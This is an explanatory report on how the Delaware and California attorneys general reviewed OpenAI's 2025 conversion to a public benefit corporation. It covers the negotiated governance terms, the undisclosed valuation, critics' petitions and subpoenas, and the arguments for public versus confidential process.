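# Confidential negotiation and public process in the attorney-general review of OpenAI's restructuring

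## How the two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI and what they published

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization that turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and received about a quarter of its shares.

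Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, both had the power to challenge OpenAI's restructuring in court. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. Both attorneys general spent more than a year on their reviews, negotiated conditions with OpenAI in private, and then agreed not to object. Critics say the size of the charity's assets called for public hearings, a published valuation and written reasons for the decision. Defenders say private talks won terms that an open proceeding might not have won.

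### Why an attorney general speaks for a charity

A business corporation's shareholders can sue if its directors sell its property too cheaply, but a charity has no owners to do this. Its directors hold the property for a public purpose, and the people who stand to benefit are usually too many and too scattered to defend it themselves, so state law gives that task to the attorney general. OpenAI is an extreme case because its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's press release announcing the outcome, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity".

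California's authority comes from a state law on the supervision of charitable trustees and fundraisers. The law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General (2025) cited it in his office's signed memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated October 27, 2025 (the California memorandum).

In such a case, an attorney general protects charitable assets, the property that a nonprofit holds for its stated public purpose and may not hand over to private owners for less than it is worth. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI pledged in its founding documents that all "assets are irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. A transfer of all or part of a nonprofit's business or assets to for-profit ownership is called a conversion. The reviewing official considers whether the charity receives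 fair value for what it gives up and whether that value will go on serving the original purpose.

In most conversions the property is something like a hospital or an insurance business, but OpenAI's nonprofit owned mainly a set of rights over a company. In 2019 it had set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing, with a limit on investors' returns called the profit cap. The nonprofit had the right to profits above the cap, to control management, and to govern AGI if the company ever built it. Its ordinary equity was small. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares these rights with OpenAI's first plan and the final result. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups. The comparison, abridged here, draws on company filings and press reports.

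| What the nonprofit held | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Management-level control | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Approval rights over safety and security decisions; sole power to appoint PBC directors, shared power to remove them |
| Priority of mission over profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
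| Governance of AGI | Reserved to the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Equity | About 2%, by press reports of 2023 | About $30 billion, by press reports of January 2025 | 26%, at a value of about $130 billion |
| Profits above the cap | All of them | None | None, but a warrant for more shares |

The warrant in the last row entitles the nonprofit to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In effect, the nonprofit exchanged an unlimited claim on extraordinary profits and broad control of the business for a fixed share of the company, a conditional claim to more, and narrower control. Whether that was an even trade depends partly on figures that OpenAI did not disclose.

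### From the first inquiries to the October notice

Pressure on both offices began before OpenAI had announced any restructuring. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned after most of the staff threatened to quit. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, then wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* recounts. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit, and that any for-profit company taking control of it should pay a wholly separate charity for that control. In October 2024 he put the price at $30 billion or more.

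The exact start of California's review is unclear. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation "over the last year and a half", which would mean it began around spring 2024. This was some months before Reuters reported, in September 2024, that OpenAI planned to move its core business out of the nonprofit's control. In Delaware, Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan.

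California took its first known formal step on December 6, 2024, when Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI. He reminded OpenAI of the clauses that dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked how the company planned to restructure, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth, and he set a deadline of January 8. When The Markup asked whether OpenAI had replied, the attorney general's office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

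OpenAI published its plan at the end of December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, Delaware disclosed its own inquiry in an amicus brief, a court filing by someone who is not a party to the lawsuit.

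In April 2025 Bonta's office refused to grant Elon Musk relator status, which would have let him sue in the name of the state. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with Altman, was already suing the company over the restructuring. The office wrote that Musk had not shown that his suit would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, as Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI promptly told the federal judge in Musk's case about the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The refusal is a rare instance in the review of an office giving written reasons that outsiders could read at the time.

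On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussion with the two states. But OpenAI made clear in the same announcement that it would remove the profit caps. The two offices then reviewed a new proposal, in which the nonprofit would stay in charge but exchange its claim on profits above the cap for stock.

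Safety became part of the talks in late summer 2025. After reports of suicides and other deaths linked to ChatGPT, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board in September and warned that they would enforce safe deployment as part of the charitable mission. The California memorandum includes a commitment to keep reducing risks "to teens and others".

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025. The memorandum followed on October 27, and both attorneys general announced their decisions on October 28, the day the deal closed. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice of certain later changes, such as a change of control of the PBC. That is longer than the 17 days between the first notice and the memorandum, although Bonta's staff had known the outline of the plan since May. People outside the talks learned the final terms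 and the decision on the same day.

### Who did the work

Jennings hired outside advisers and named them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* identifies them as the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company, which served as financial adviser. They supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI. Jennings's spokesman told the newspaper that such interventions are rare in Delaware and usually concern nonprofit hospitals.

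It is less clear what Jennings asked Moelis to produce. In late May 2025, Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the bank would help her complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. By October, the official description was broader and vaguer, saying that Moelis had helped "to fully analyze the proposed transaction", which could refer to either of two quite different products.

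An independent appraisal is an estimate of what assets are worth, by an expert who does not work for the parties to the deal. A fairness opinion is a financial adviser's statement that a price falls within a fair range. Suppose a charity gives up property in return for shares worth $100 million. An appraiser might value the property at $120 million, and everyone could then see the $20 million shortfall. A bank writing a fairness opinion might decide that anything from $90 million to $130 million is fair, and endorse the $100 million without stating its best estimate of the property's value.

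Moelis worked for Delaware Attorney General Jennings, so an estimate by the bank of the nonprofit's assets would count as an independent appraisal in this sense. Delaware's announcement includes neither an estimate from Moelis nor its conclusion about the price. In a Fortune commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), two leaders in a coalition of critics, went further and wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Nobody confirmed it publicly, but Jennings's office has apparently not disclosed whether Moelis did so privately.

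California's team is harder to identify. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed the memorandum for the state, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI, signed for the company. The memorandum refers several times to the attorney general's "advisors" but does not name them, and the office does not appear to have identified them elsewhere. They may have been outside bankers, outside lawyers or both. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine future transactions that require notice, so it does not help identify who examined this one. The two states coordinated their reviews, and California may have had access to Moelis's work, but neither the memorandum nor Delaware's press release mentions such sharing.

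### What the two offices agreed to

The two states each promised not to oppose the deal, although press accounts often describe them as having approved it. Jennings's document is titled Statement of No Objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Such a promise commits a state only to staying out of court, and in this case only while certain conditions hold, whereas an approval would normally imply that an official had examined the transaction and judged it lawful or fair.

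The conditions in the two documents are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and cited them by paragraph in both, and the paragraph numbers run almost in step. Most concern governance:

- The nonprofit keeps a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, and on safety and security issues its directors may consider only that mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
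- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to AI systems or halt their release. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- The nonprofit receives access to the PBC's research, models and staff without charge, so far as it reasonably needs them for its mission.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes in its governance.

Other terms set up continuing supervision. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available every quarter. The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which Delaware law does not otherwise require of PBCs. It must also adopt the OpenAI Charter, an earlier statement of principles that includes a pledge to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes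 close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the charter was one of the key concessions. Only California obtained a promise that OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties.

These commitments are enforceable, and a reader can check OpenAI's later conduct against many of them. The attorneys general published much less about the financial terms. The California memorandum contains no valuation, no mention of the 26% stake or the warrant, and no account of what the nonprofit gave up when the profit caps ended. Delaware's press release lists fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among Jennings's three main concerns but gives no figures, and the public learned the size of the stake from OpenAI.

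### Paragraphs 22 and 28

The California memorandum addresses the price in a single clause, which states that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. The clause is in paragraph 22, where the attorney general agrees not to object. He relies on the "Information" (whatever documents and information OpenAI and its advisers supplied during the review) and the "Representations" (the numbered statements and promises from OpenAI that make up most of the memorandum).

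The undertaking holds only if OpenAI's business has not changed materially in a way that makes the information out of date, OpenAI left out no fact material to the review, and the nonprofit's own board approved the deal.

The wording doesn't make clear whose judgment of fairness this was. Bonta's staff may have studied the figures and reached the conclusion themselves. But the clause is in a list of things the attorney general is relying on, and people seldom say they are relying on their own conclusions. Paragraph 28 adds support for the reading that the judgment was not his office's own. In it, the attorney general states that he knows of no facts contrary to the representations, and that he is "expressly and solely relying" on them and on the information supplied. The same sentence records that OpenAI has vouched for the accuracy of both on every material point.

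Taken literally, "solely" excludes any outside evidence as a ground for the decision, including anything that Moelis may have found for Delaware. California's advisers could still have built their own valuation from OpenAI's documents, but the inputs would have come from the company under review. The numbered representations deal with control, safety, board membership, reporting and notice. None of them contains a price or an argument that the price was fair, so paragraph 22 relies on a proposition about fairness that the memorandum does not support.

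There is a good legal reason for drafting an agreement this way. Because the attorney general made his position contingent on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, a false or missing fact could free him to object. Paragraph 28 also reserves all his rights, and paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta kept open the option of arguing in court later that the deal was unfair, which might have been awkward if he had published his own finding that it was fair.

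The protection works only if somebody notices the error. OpenAI's submissions to the attorney general's office were not published, so they could be checked mostly by the people who wrote them and the officials who had already accepted them. An outside economist or a rival bidder could not point out a mistaken assumption in a valuation they had not seen.

### What stayed out of public view

The next table lists the review's main documents and their status at the end of 2025. Some of the public documents came from the attorneys general, and others came from OpenAI or journalists.

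| Document | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Delaware's press release and Statement of No Objection | Public, from Jennings's office |
| California memorandum and Bonta's statement | Public, from Bonta's office |
| California's letter of inquiry, December 2024 | Public through press reports |
| California's refusal of relator status to Musk | Public since April 15, 2025 |
| OpenAI's reply to the critics' petition, May 2025 | Public through a journalist |
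| Moelis's analysis for Delaware | Apparently unpublished |
| Any financial analysis by California's advisers | Apparently unpublished |
| OpenAI's other submissions to the two offices | Largely unpublished |
| Minutes or other records of the negotiations | Apparently unpublished |
| Number of shares under the warrant; details of the old profit caps | Undisclosed by OpenAI |
| Board resolution of September 15, 2024 on the safety committee's powers | Undisclosed by OpenAI |

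The last entry shows how an unpublished document can make a published one less useful. In paragraph 9 of the memorandum, OpenAI promises that the safety committee will have the authorities set out in that board resolution, and the paragraph quotes one sentence of it. Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that the rest was not public, so outsiders could not tell how far the committee's powers reached, even though those powers were among the most important concessions the states had won. Paragraph 9 also requires a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require its publication.

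The attorneys general also published no findings, meaning a written statement of the facts they found and the reasons for their decisions. Findings would have shown, for example, what value the officials placed on profits above the cap, and why they accepted a 26% stake and a warrant as making up for the loss. The California memorandum records what OpenAI promised and what the state promised in return. Delaware's press release adds a short history of the review and a statement of Jennings's aims. Neither document explains how the evidence led to the result, and neither describes the evidence on the financial terms.

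Neither state appears to have held a public hearing, an official session, announced beforehand, at which outsiders may speak on a transaction before the decision. The two offices' accounts of their work mention investigation, outside advisers, coordination and long negotiation, but no hearing.

### How outsiders took part

People outside the talks reached the attorneys general, mostly in writing, and held very different views. Meta, a competitor, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop the conversion and warning that start-ups might otherwise enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Fortune reported that in the spring former OpenAI researchers signed an open letter against the plan. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked both officials to reject a later version of the plan, which would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

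The most formal submission was a petition that about 60 nonprofits and labor advocates, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, sent to Bonta on April 9, 2025. They asked him to take legal action to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before any restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) accuses the company of several violations of law, beginning with a failure to protect nonprofit assets for a charitable purpose. A petition of this type obliges the office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners became known as the EyesOnOpenAI coalition.

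On May 15, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. Although the critics had made their case publicly, OpenAI sent its reply only to Bonta, and it went unreported until a journalist described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. At a hearing, or under a rule that both sides' filings go on a public docket, the petitioners could have read the reply as it came in and contested it.

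The effect of the letters and the petition is hard to determine. Not For Private Gain judged that the final terms met many, but far from all, of the objections in its letter of May 12, 2025, and it thanked the coalition and the former employees for their part in the result. OpenAI abandoned its first plan less than a month after the petition, which is consistent with outside pressure having played a part. But the two offices had been pressing the company since 2024, and without findings from them, nobody can trace a particular concession to a particular submission. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's press release contains a record of meetings with outside groups.

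The closest thing to a public forum came from OpenAI. In the spring of 2025, while weighing its options, the company appointed a temporary nonprofit commission to advise it on the use of its charitable assets. The members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who once ran the California Endowment, a health charity that grew out of an insurer's conversion in the 1990s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes how the commission held forums across California and invited community and civic leaders to discuss the effects of AI and the role OpenAI's philanthropy might play.

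The commission recommended a community fund, and in September 2025 OpenAI announced one of $50 million. More than 200 nonprofits received grants from it that December. The commission also called for more transparency and a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business. Its advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after delivering its report.

The forums differed from a public hearing in that OpenAI, the company under review, chose the commissioners, and no state official was there to make a decision. Speakers discussed how a wealthy OpenAI charity should spend its money. The private talks covered how large a share of the company the charity should receive and what it should get for giving up the profits above the cap. OpenAI announced the community fund a month before it gave California formal notice of the transaction, so speakers at the forums did not have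 the final terms.

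## The case for a public process

Outsiders wrote at length about what the attorneys general should decide, but much less about the process for deciding it. Three groups did most of the writing, including Public Citizen and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Public Citizen began in January 2024, and by June it was asking California to investigate what the nonprofit was worth (*California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*). EyesOnOpenAI, which includes the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and Bracy's group TechEquity, grew out of a letter that California foundations and nonprofits sent to Bonta in January 2025.

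Former OpenAI employees and scholars, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter that Not For Private Gain (2025) sent to both attorneys general in April. All three groups thought OpenAI's plan endangered the charity, but they disagreed about the remedy.

### The petition, request by request

The coalition's fullest statement is the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), filed on April 9. The foundation's press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, summarizes the demands. The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities.

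The petitioners wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI and seek an injunction blocking the restructuring until he had dealt with every concern about assets, control and purpose. This was a request about procedure, since it left the final terms open. A lawsuit would also have made much of the dispute public, because lawsuits produce public filings and judges usually give written reasons for their decisions. OpenAI could have asked the court to seal its financial documents, and a settlement could have ended the case as quietly as the memorandum ended the review. But Bonta would at least have had to state in a complaint what he thought OpenAI had done wrong.

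For the valuation, the petitioners asked for forensic accounting and a full record of the assets that the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed. They said that the valuation must include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and must come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount that Musk and fellow investors had bid for the assets. The press release used a figure of up to $300 billion, which probably overstated the nonprofit's claim because it was the reported value of the whole company, including the part that investors had paid for. In October, the nonprofit received a stake valued at about $130 billion. This was above the petition's minimum, but by then the company's estimated value had risen to about $500 billion.

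The demand for a transfer to independent charities concerned only the outcome. The petitioners wanted the recipients to have their own boards, no ties to OpenAI's managers or investors, and a record that showed they could pursue the original mission. Their model was the health-plan conversions of the 1990s, which had created two of the signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. The coalition lost most clearly on this point. The shares went to the OpenAI Foundation, and all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

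Bonta could have met the petition's demands on value and transfer without telling the public how he arrived at the valuation. The requested relief does not include a public hearing, publication of the valuation or written findings.

### Who asked for openness

The coalition had come closer to asking for a public process in its first letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated January 29. The coalition cited the California legislature's response to the conversions of Blue Cross of California and other health nonprofits as a precedent for strong oversight. The legislature's 1996 law required public input, an independent assessment of market value and the attorney general's written consent for later conversions in that sector. In the letter, the coalition asked Bonta for an investigation, a lawsuit, an independent valuation before any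 restructuring, and a meeting, but it did not ask him to hold a hearing on OpenAI.

Public Citizen (2024) had proposed public reporting four months earlier, but on OpenAI's progress toward AGI rather than the price of the conversion. OpenAI would pay for an independent board of experts to track that progress. The board would send detailed accounts to the attorney general and issue brief reports to the public, with some protection for trade secrets.

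In August 2025, more than 100 AI experts, former OpenAI staff, public figures and civil society groups signed an open letter about the restructuring. Not For Private Gain organized it with EyesOnOpenAI and The Midas Project, according to the AI policy group Encode (2025). The letter asked OpenAI for "at least a basic level of transparency" (quoted in Futurism) and listed seven demands. The attorneys general also held information about the plan and could have released some of it or required OpenAI to do so.

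More requests followed the October deal, including one that the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced in May 2026. The next table includes these requests.

| Date | Who asked | Addressed to | Request on valuation or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Public Citizen | California | Investigate the nonprofit's status and valuation |
| September 30, 2024 | Public Citizen | California | Make OpenAI pay for control and for the profit caps; public reports on progress toward AGI |
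| January 29, 2025 | San Francisco Foundation and allies | California | Independent valuation before any restructuring |
| April 9, 2025 | San Francisco Foundation and allies | California | Forensic accounting and full market value |
| April 2025 | Not For Private Gain | Both states | Put 13 questions to OpenAI and obtain its internal analyses of profits above the cap |
| August 4, 2025 | Joint open letter | OpenAI | Public answers about the restructuring |
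| September 12, 2025 | Public Citizen | Both states | Reject the plan; the $100 billion stake "requires scrutiny" |
| November 2025 | Not For Private Gain | OpenAI | Publish the warrant's terms and the documents on the safety committee's powers |
| May 6, 2026 | EyesOnOpenAI | California | Independent third-party valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public |
| July 2026 | EyesOnOpenAI | US Securities and Exchange Commission | Full disclosure of governance risks to investors |

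Several of these requests are for an independent valuation, but none is for a published valuation, a public hearing, or public findings. The case for those steps starts from the critics' premises and goes further than their letters did.

### Why the public might need to see the reasons

The first premise is that members of the public usually cannot sue to protect a charity's property. In its January letter, the coalition told Bonta that only his office could achieve what the coalition wanted. His office refused to let even Musk, who had given OpenAI about $45 million, sue on the state's behalf. Musk could still pursue his own claims in federal court, but few other people had claims of their own.

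The move to a PBC does little to help. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies pointed out in the petition that Delaware law lets only shareholders with a substantial stake sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2025) added in its May 12 letter that no reported case showed a shareholder enforcing such a purpose in the decade or more since the law passed. As a partial remedy, it had proposed in its April letter to let "parties with a special interest" enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission alongside the attorneys general and the nonprofit's directors.

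If the attorney general is in practice the public's only agent, the public needs a way to judge the agent's work. Voters elect both attorneys general and can remove them, but to use that power sensibly they need to know what an official gave up and why. California said very little during the review. Its attorney general's office declined to comment to The Markup (2025) and, according to an Associated Press story that MarketBeat carried in April 2025, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Such silence is normal while an official is still gathering evidence and may sue. Once the official has signed an agreement, it is harder to justify withholding the reasons for it and the figures that no longer have commercial value.

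The lack of information also made outside advice less useful. By May 12, OpenAI had published so few details of its revised plan that Not For Private Gain had to analyze the structure Delaware law would produce by default. The group's main objection was that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. The final agreements imposed that duty only for safety and security decisions. If the critics had seen a draft, they could have argued about which decisions the duty should cover.

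OpenAI's negotiators also knew far more than outsiders about what the nonprofit was giving up. In the petition, the coalition complained that issues about the share and value of the nonprofit's assets were "hidden from view". Outsiders did not know how large the nonprofit's existing stake was, or whether it had bargained at arm's length in the deals that diluted it. Public Citizen estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion by applying the usual premium that buyers pay for control, 20% to 30%, to the company's reported value of $150 billion. It argued that the nonprofit should receive a separate payment for the profit caps, but it could not estimate their value from public figures.

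A year later, Public Citizen proposed a formula for that payment. OpenAI was then offering the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in exchange for ending the caps. The group argued that the minimum should be the difference between the company's estimated value of $500 billion and its value with the caps still in place. The nonprofit would be owed $150 billion if the capped company were worth $350 billion, but only $50 billion, half of what OpenAI was offering, if it were worth $450 billion. Public Citizen suspected that the difference exceeded $100 billion but had no estimate of the capped company's value.

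The formula is open to challenge because part of the difference might come from new investment that a simpler structure attracts, and the investors could reasonably claim some of that gain. An economist could have raised this objection at a hearing, and OpenAI could have replied with figures. Because the negotiation was private, the officials and their advisers had to think of such points themselves.

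An attorney general can narrow the gap in knowledge by hiring experts, as Jennings did with Moelis. The argument from unequal information therefore applies more strongly to Bonta, who agreed to language saying he relied solely on OpenAI's information and promises. It also supports publishing an appraisal and findings more than it supports holding a hearing. Officials could publish these after the decision and let people judge the result. A hearing beforehand is worth holding only if outsiders know something, or can spot an error, that the officials and their advisers would miss.

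Published reasons would also help in future cases. The coalition warned in its petition that the outcome would become a "key precedent", and that other start-ups might copy OpenAI by using a charity's tax advantages while they grew and then turning to private profit. It was mainly concerned about the example a bad result would set, but even a good result is a poor guide without published reasons. A charity planning a similar deal can see that two states accepted a 26% stake and a warrant, but not whether they would have accepted 20%, how they valued the profit caps, or how much credit they gave OpenAI for the safety terms. The next attorney general to negotiate such a deal will lack the same information, and may have less money for advisers.

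### The subpoenas to critics

Criticizing OpenAI could also have legal consequences. About two weeks before the deal closed, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company had received subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence). OpenAI issued them in its litigation with Musk. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, The Midas Project and Encode, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. The subpoenas that reporters reviewed sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

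OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of the existing case and were meant to preserve evidence, The Decoder reported. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk challenged it, and the company wanted to know whether they had coordinated with him and who had paid for their campaigns. The San Francisco Foundation, The Midas Project and Encode all denied that Musk had funded them.

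The company's explanation fits some recipients better than others. Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, and OpenAI's subpoena to the group covered any role Musk had played in founding it. Questions about that link are ordinary in a lawsuit. But six of the seven nonprofits had taken no part in the case. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode and a co-author of the Not For Private Gain letters, received his subpoena at home. Recipients said that OpenAI also wanted private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that seems further removed from a dispute over OpenAI's founding.

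The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation, and some reported that insurers had refused them coverage. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that has to pay lawyers and search years of email may hesitate to write to an attorney general again. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the things that had unsettled leaders of other nonprofits and foundations.

The episode is limited evidence for a public hearing, though, because testifying at a state hearing would not have protected a group's emails or donor records from a subpoena in a federal lawsuit. That would have required something more, such as a court order limiting what OpenAI could demand. A hearing might have made it easier for people to take part without first building an organized campaign, whose funders and strategy messages a litigant could investigate. It would also have put their objections on an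 official record.

### Disagreement over the outcome

The critics disagreed about the final deal because they had wanted different things from the start. The coalition focused on money and who would hold it. In its April letter, Not For Private Gain argued that no price could compensate for the loss of control, because nobody could buy back the same influence over a leading AI company. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. On this view, even a flawless public appraisal would not have addressed the loss of control.

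In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan and gave most of the credit to the states' requirements on safety decisions and the appointment of directors. It still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission. The group could not firmly judge the financial terms because the details of the warrant and the profit caps were undisclosed. It thought it unlikely that the 26% stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had held before, but said it would be pleased if they did.

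Public Citizen called the new structure "impermissible" on the day it took effect. Better terms for the nonprofit did not satisfy the group because, as its September letter explains, it regarded the nonprofit as a "rubber stamp" for the business and wanted the states to dissolve it. In its view, more money for the nonprofit would give the company a charitable arm to promote the company's own interests.

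The coalition had moved some way toward accepting a continuing role for the nonprofit. In a CalMatters commentary, *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*, written after OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, Aguilar and Bracy asked for the transfer of only those assets "unrelated to governance" and for a more independent board to oversee the company. The October deal included neither. In a CalMatters story republished by KPBS, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could serve on both boards, and Aguilar saw no sign of meaningful change.

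These verdicts support both sides of the argument about process. The critics who had studied the governance terms most closely praised much of what the states had won in private. But they could not tell whether the public had gained or lost financially, and that question was still open a year later, along with several others. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported early signs that the nonprofit was overseeing the company too weakly, and noted that much of the relevant information was still not public. It set out what OpenAI should include in its first annual report on the mission. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, likewise faults OpenAI for lacking the transparency on safety that the company itself had called for.

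In May 2026 the coalition made much the same request about valuation as it had in January 2025. It asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to ensure that the nonprofit received what it was owed before OpenAI's planned stock offering. By July it was also writing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that decides what companies must tell investors. Aguilar and Bracy argued that buyers of OpenAI's stock needed to know that no independent appraiser had confirmed the price, since a court or regulator might later order the company to transfer more equity to the nonprofit.

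## The case for confidential negotiation

Jennings, Bonta and OpenAI have said little in public about why they negotiated in private, so others have to make much of the case for confidentiality, starting from a few official statements and a long letter that OpenAI did not publish.

### What the officials said

When the Delaware Department of Justice announced the outcome, Jennings called the process "a long and intensive negotiation". In an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), she said her aims were that the nonprofit's mission continue and that it have enough capital to pursue it. She hoped not to have to sue OpenAI but said she was "not shy" about doing so. In the California Attorney General's statement, Bonta said "extensive negotiations" had secured concessions on charitable assets, safety and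 OpenAI's presence in the state.

Both officials cited the results as evidence that the negotiations had worked. Neither appears to have explained why the talks had to be confidential, or why there could not also have been a hearing. Bonta's office came closest in January 2025, when it told CalMatters (2025) that it could not comment on an ongoing investigation, "to protect its integrity".

Investigators have sound reasons for a confidentiality rule. If OpenAI's executives had known which documents the state already held, or which legal theory it favored, they could have shaped their answers to fit. Early public comments might also have damaged the company even if it turned out to have done nothing wrong. These reasons mostly stop applying once an investigation ends, although Bonta could argue that publishing his analysis would help OpenAI's lawyers prepare for a later case.

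### OpenAI's letter of May 15

Ten days after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, its outside lawyers set out its legal position in a 13-page reply to the San Francisco Foundation's petition. Aguilar forwarded a copy to the AI newsletter Obsolete, which described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

The petitioners had accused OpenAI of failing to protect property held in charitable trust, which its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers answered that, even if such a trust existed, the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the for-profit company, and nobody had diverted that equity to private use. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to the company in 2019 and received a capped equity stake in return, at fair market value based on an independent valuation, but the lawyers did not give the figure. Their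 answer dealt mostly with the past and did not establish what the nonprofit should receive in 2025 for its claim on profits above the cap.

The lawyers denied that OpenAI had broken the rules for tax-exempt charities by letting employees and investors profit. They compared OpenAI with the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary develops the Firefox browser. The comparison is loose, because the foundation wholly owns that subsidiary and no outside investors share its profits. The lawyers also noted that when Bonta's office turned down Musk's application, it said such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

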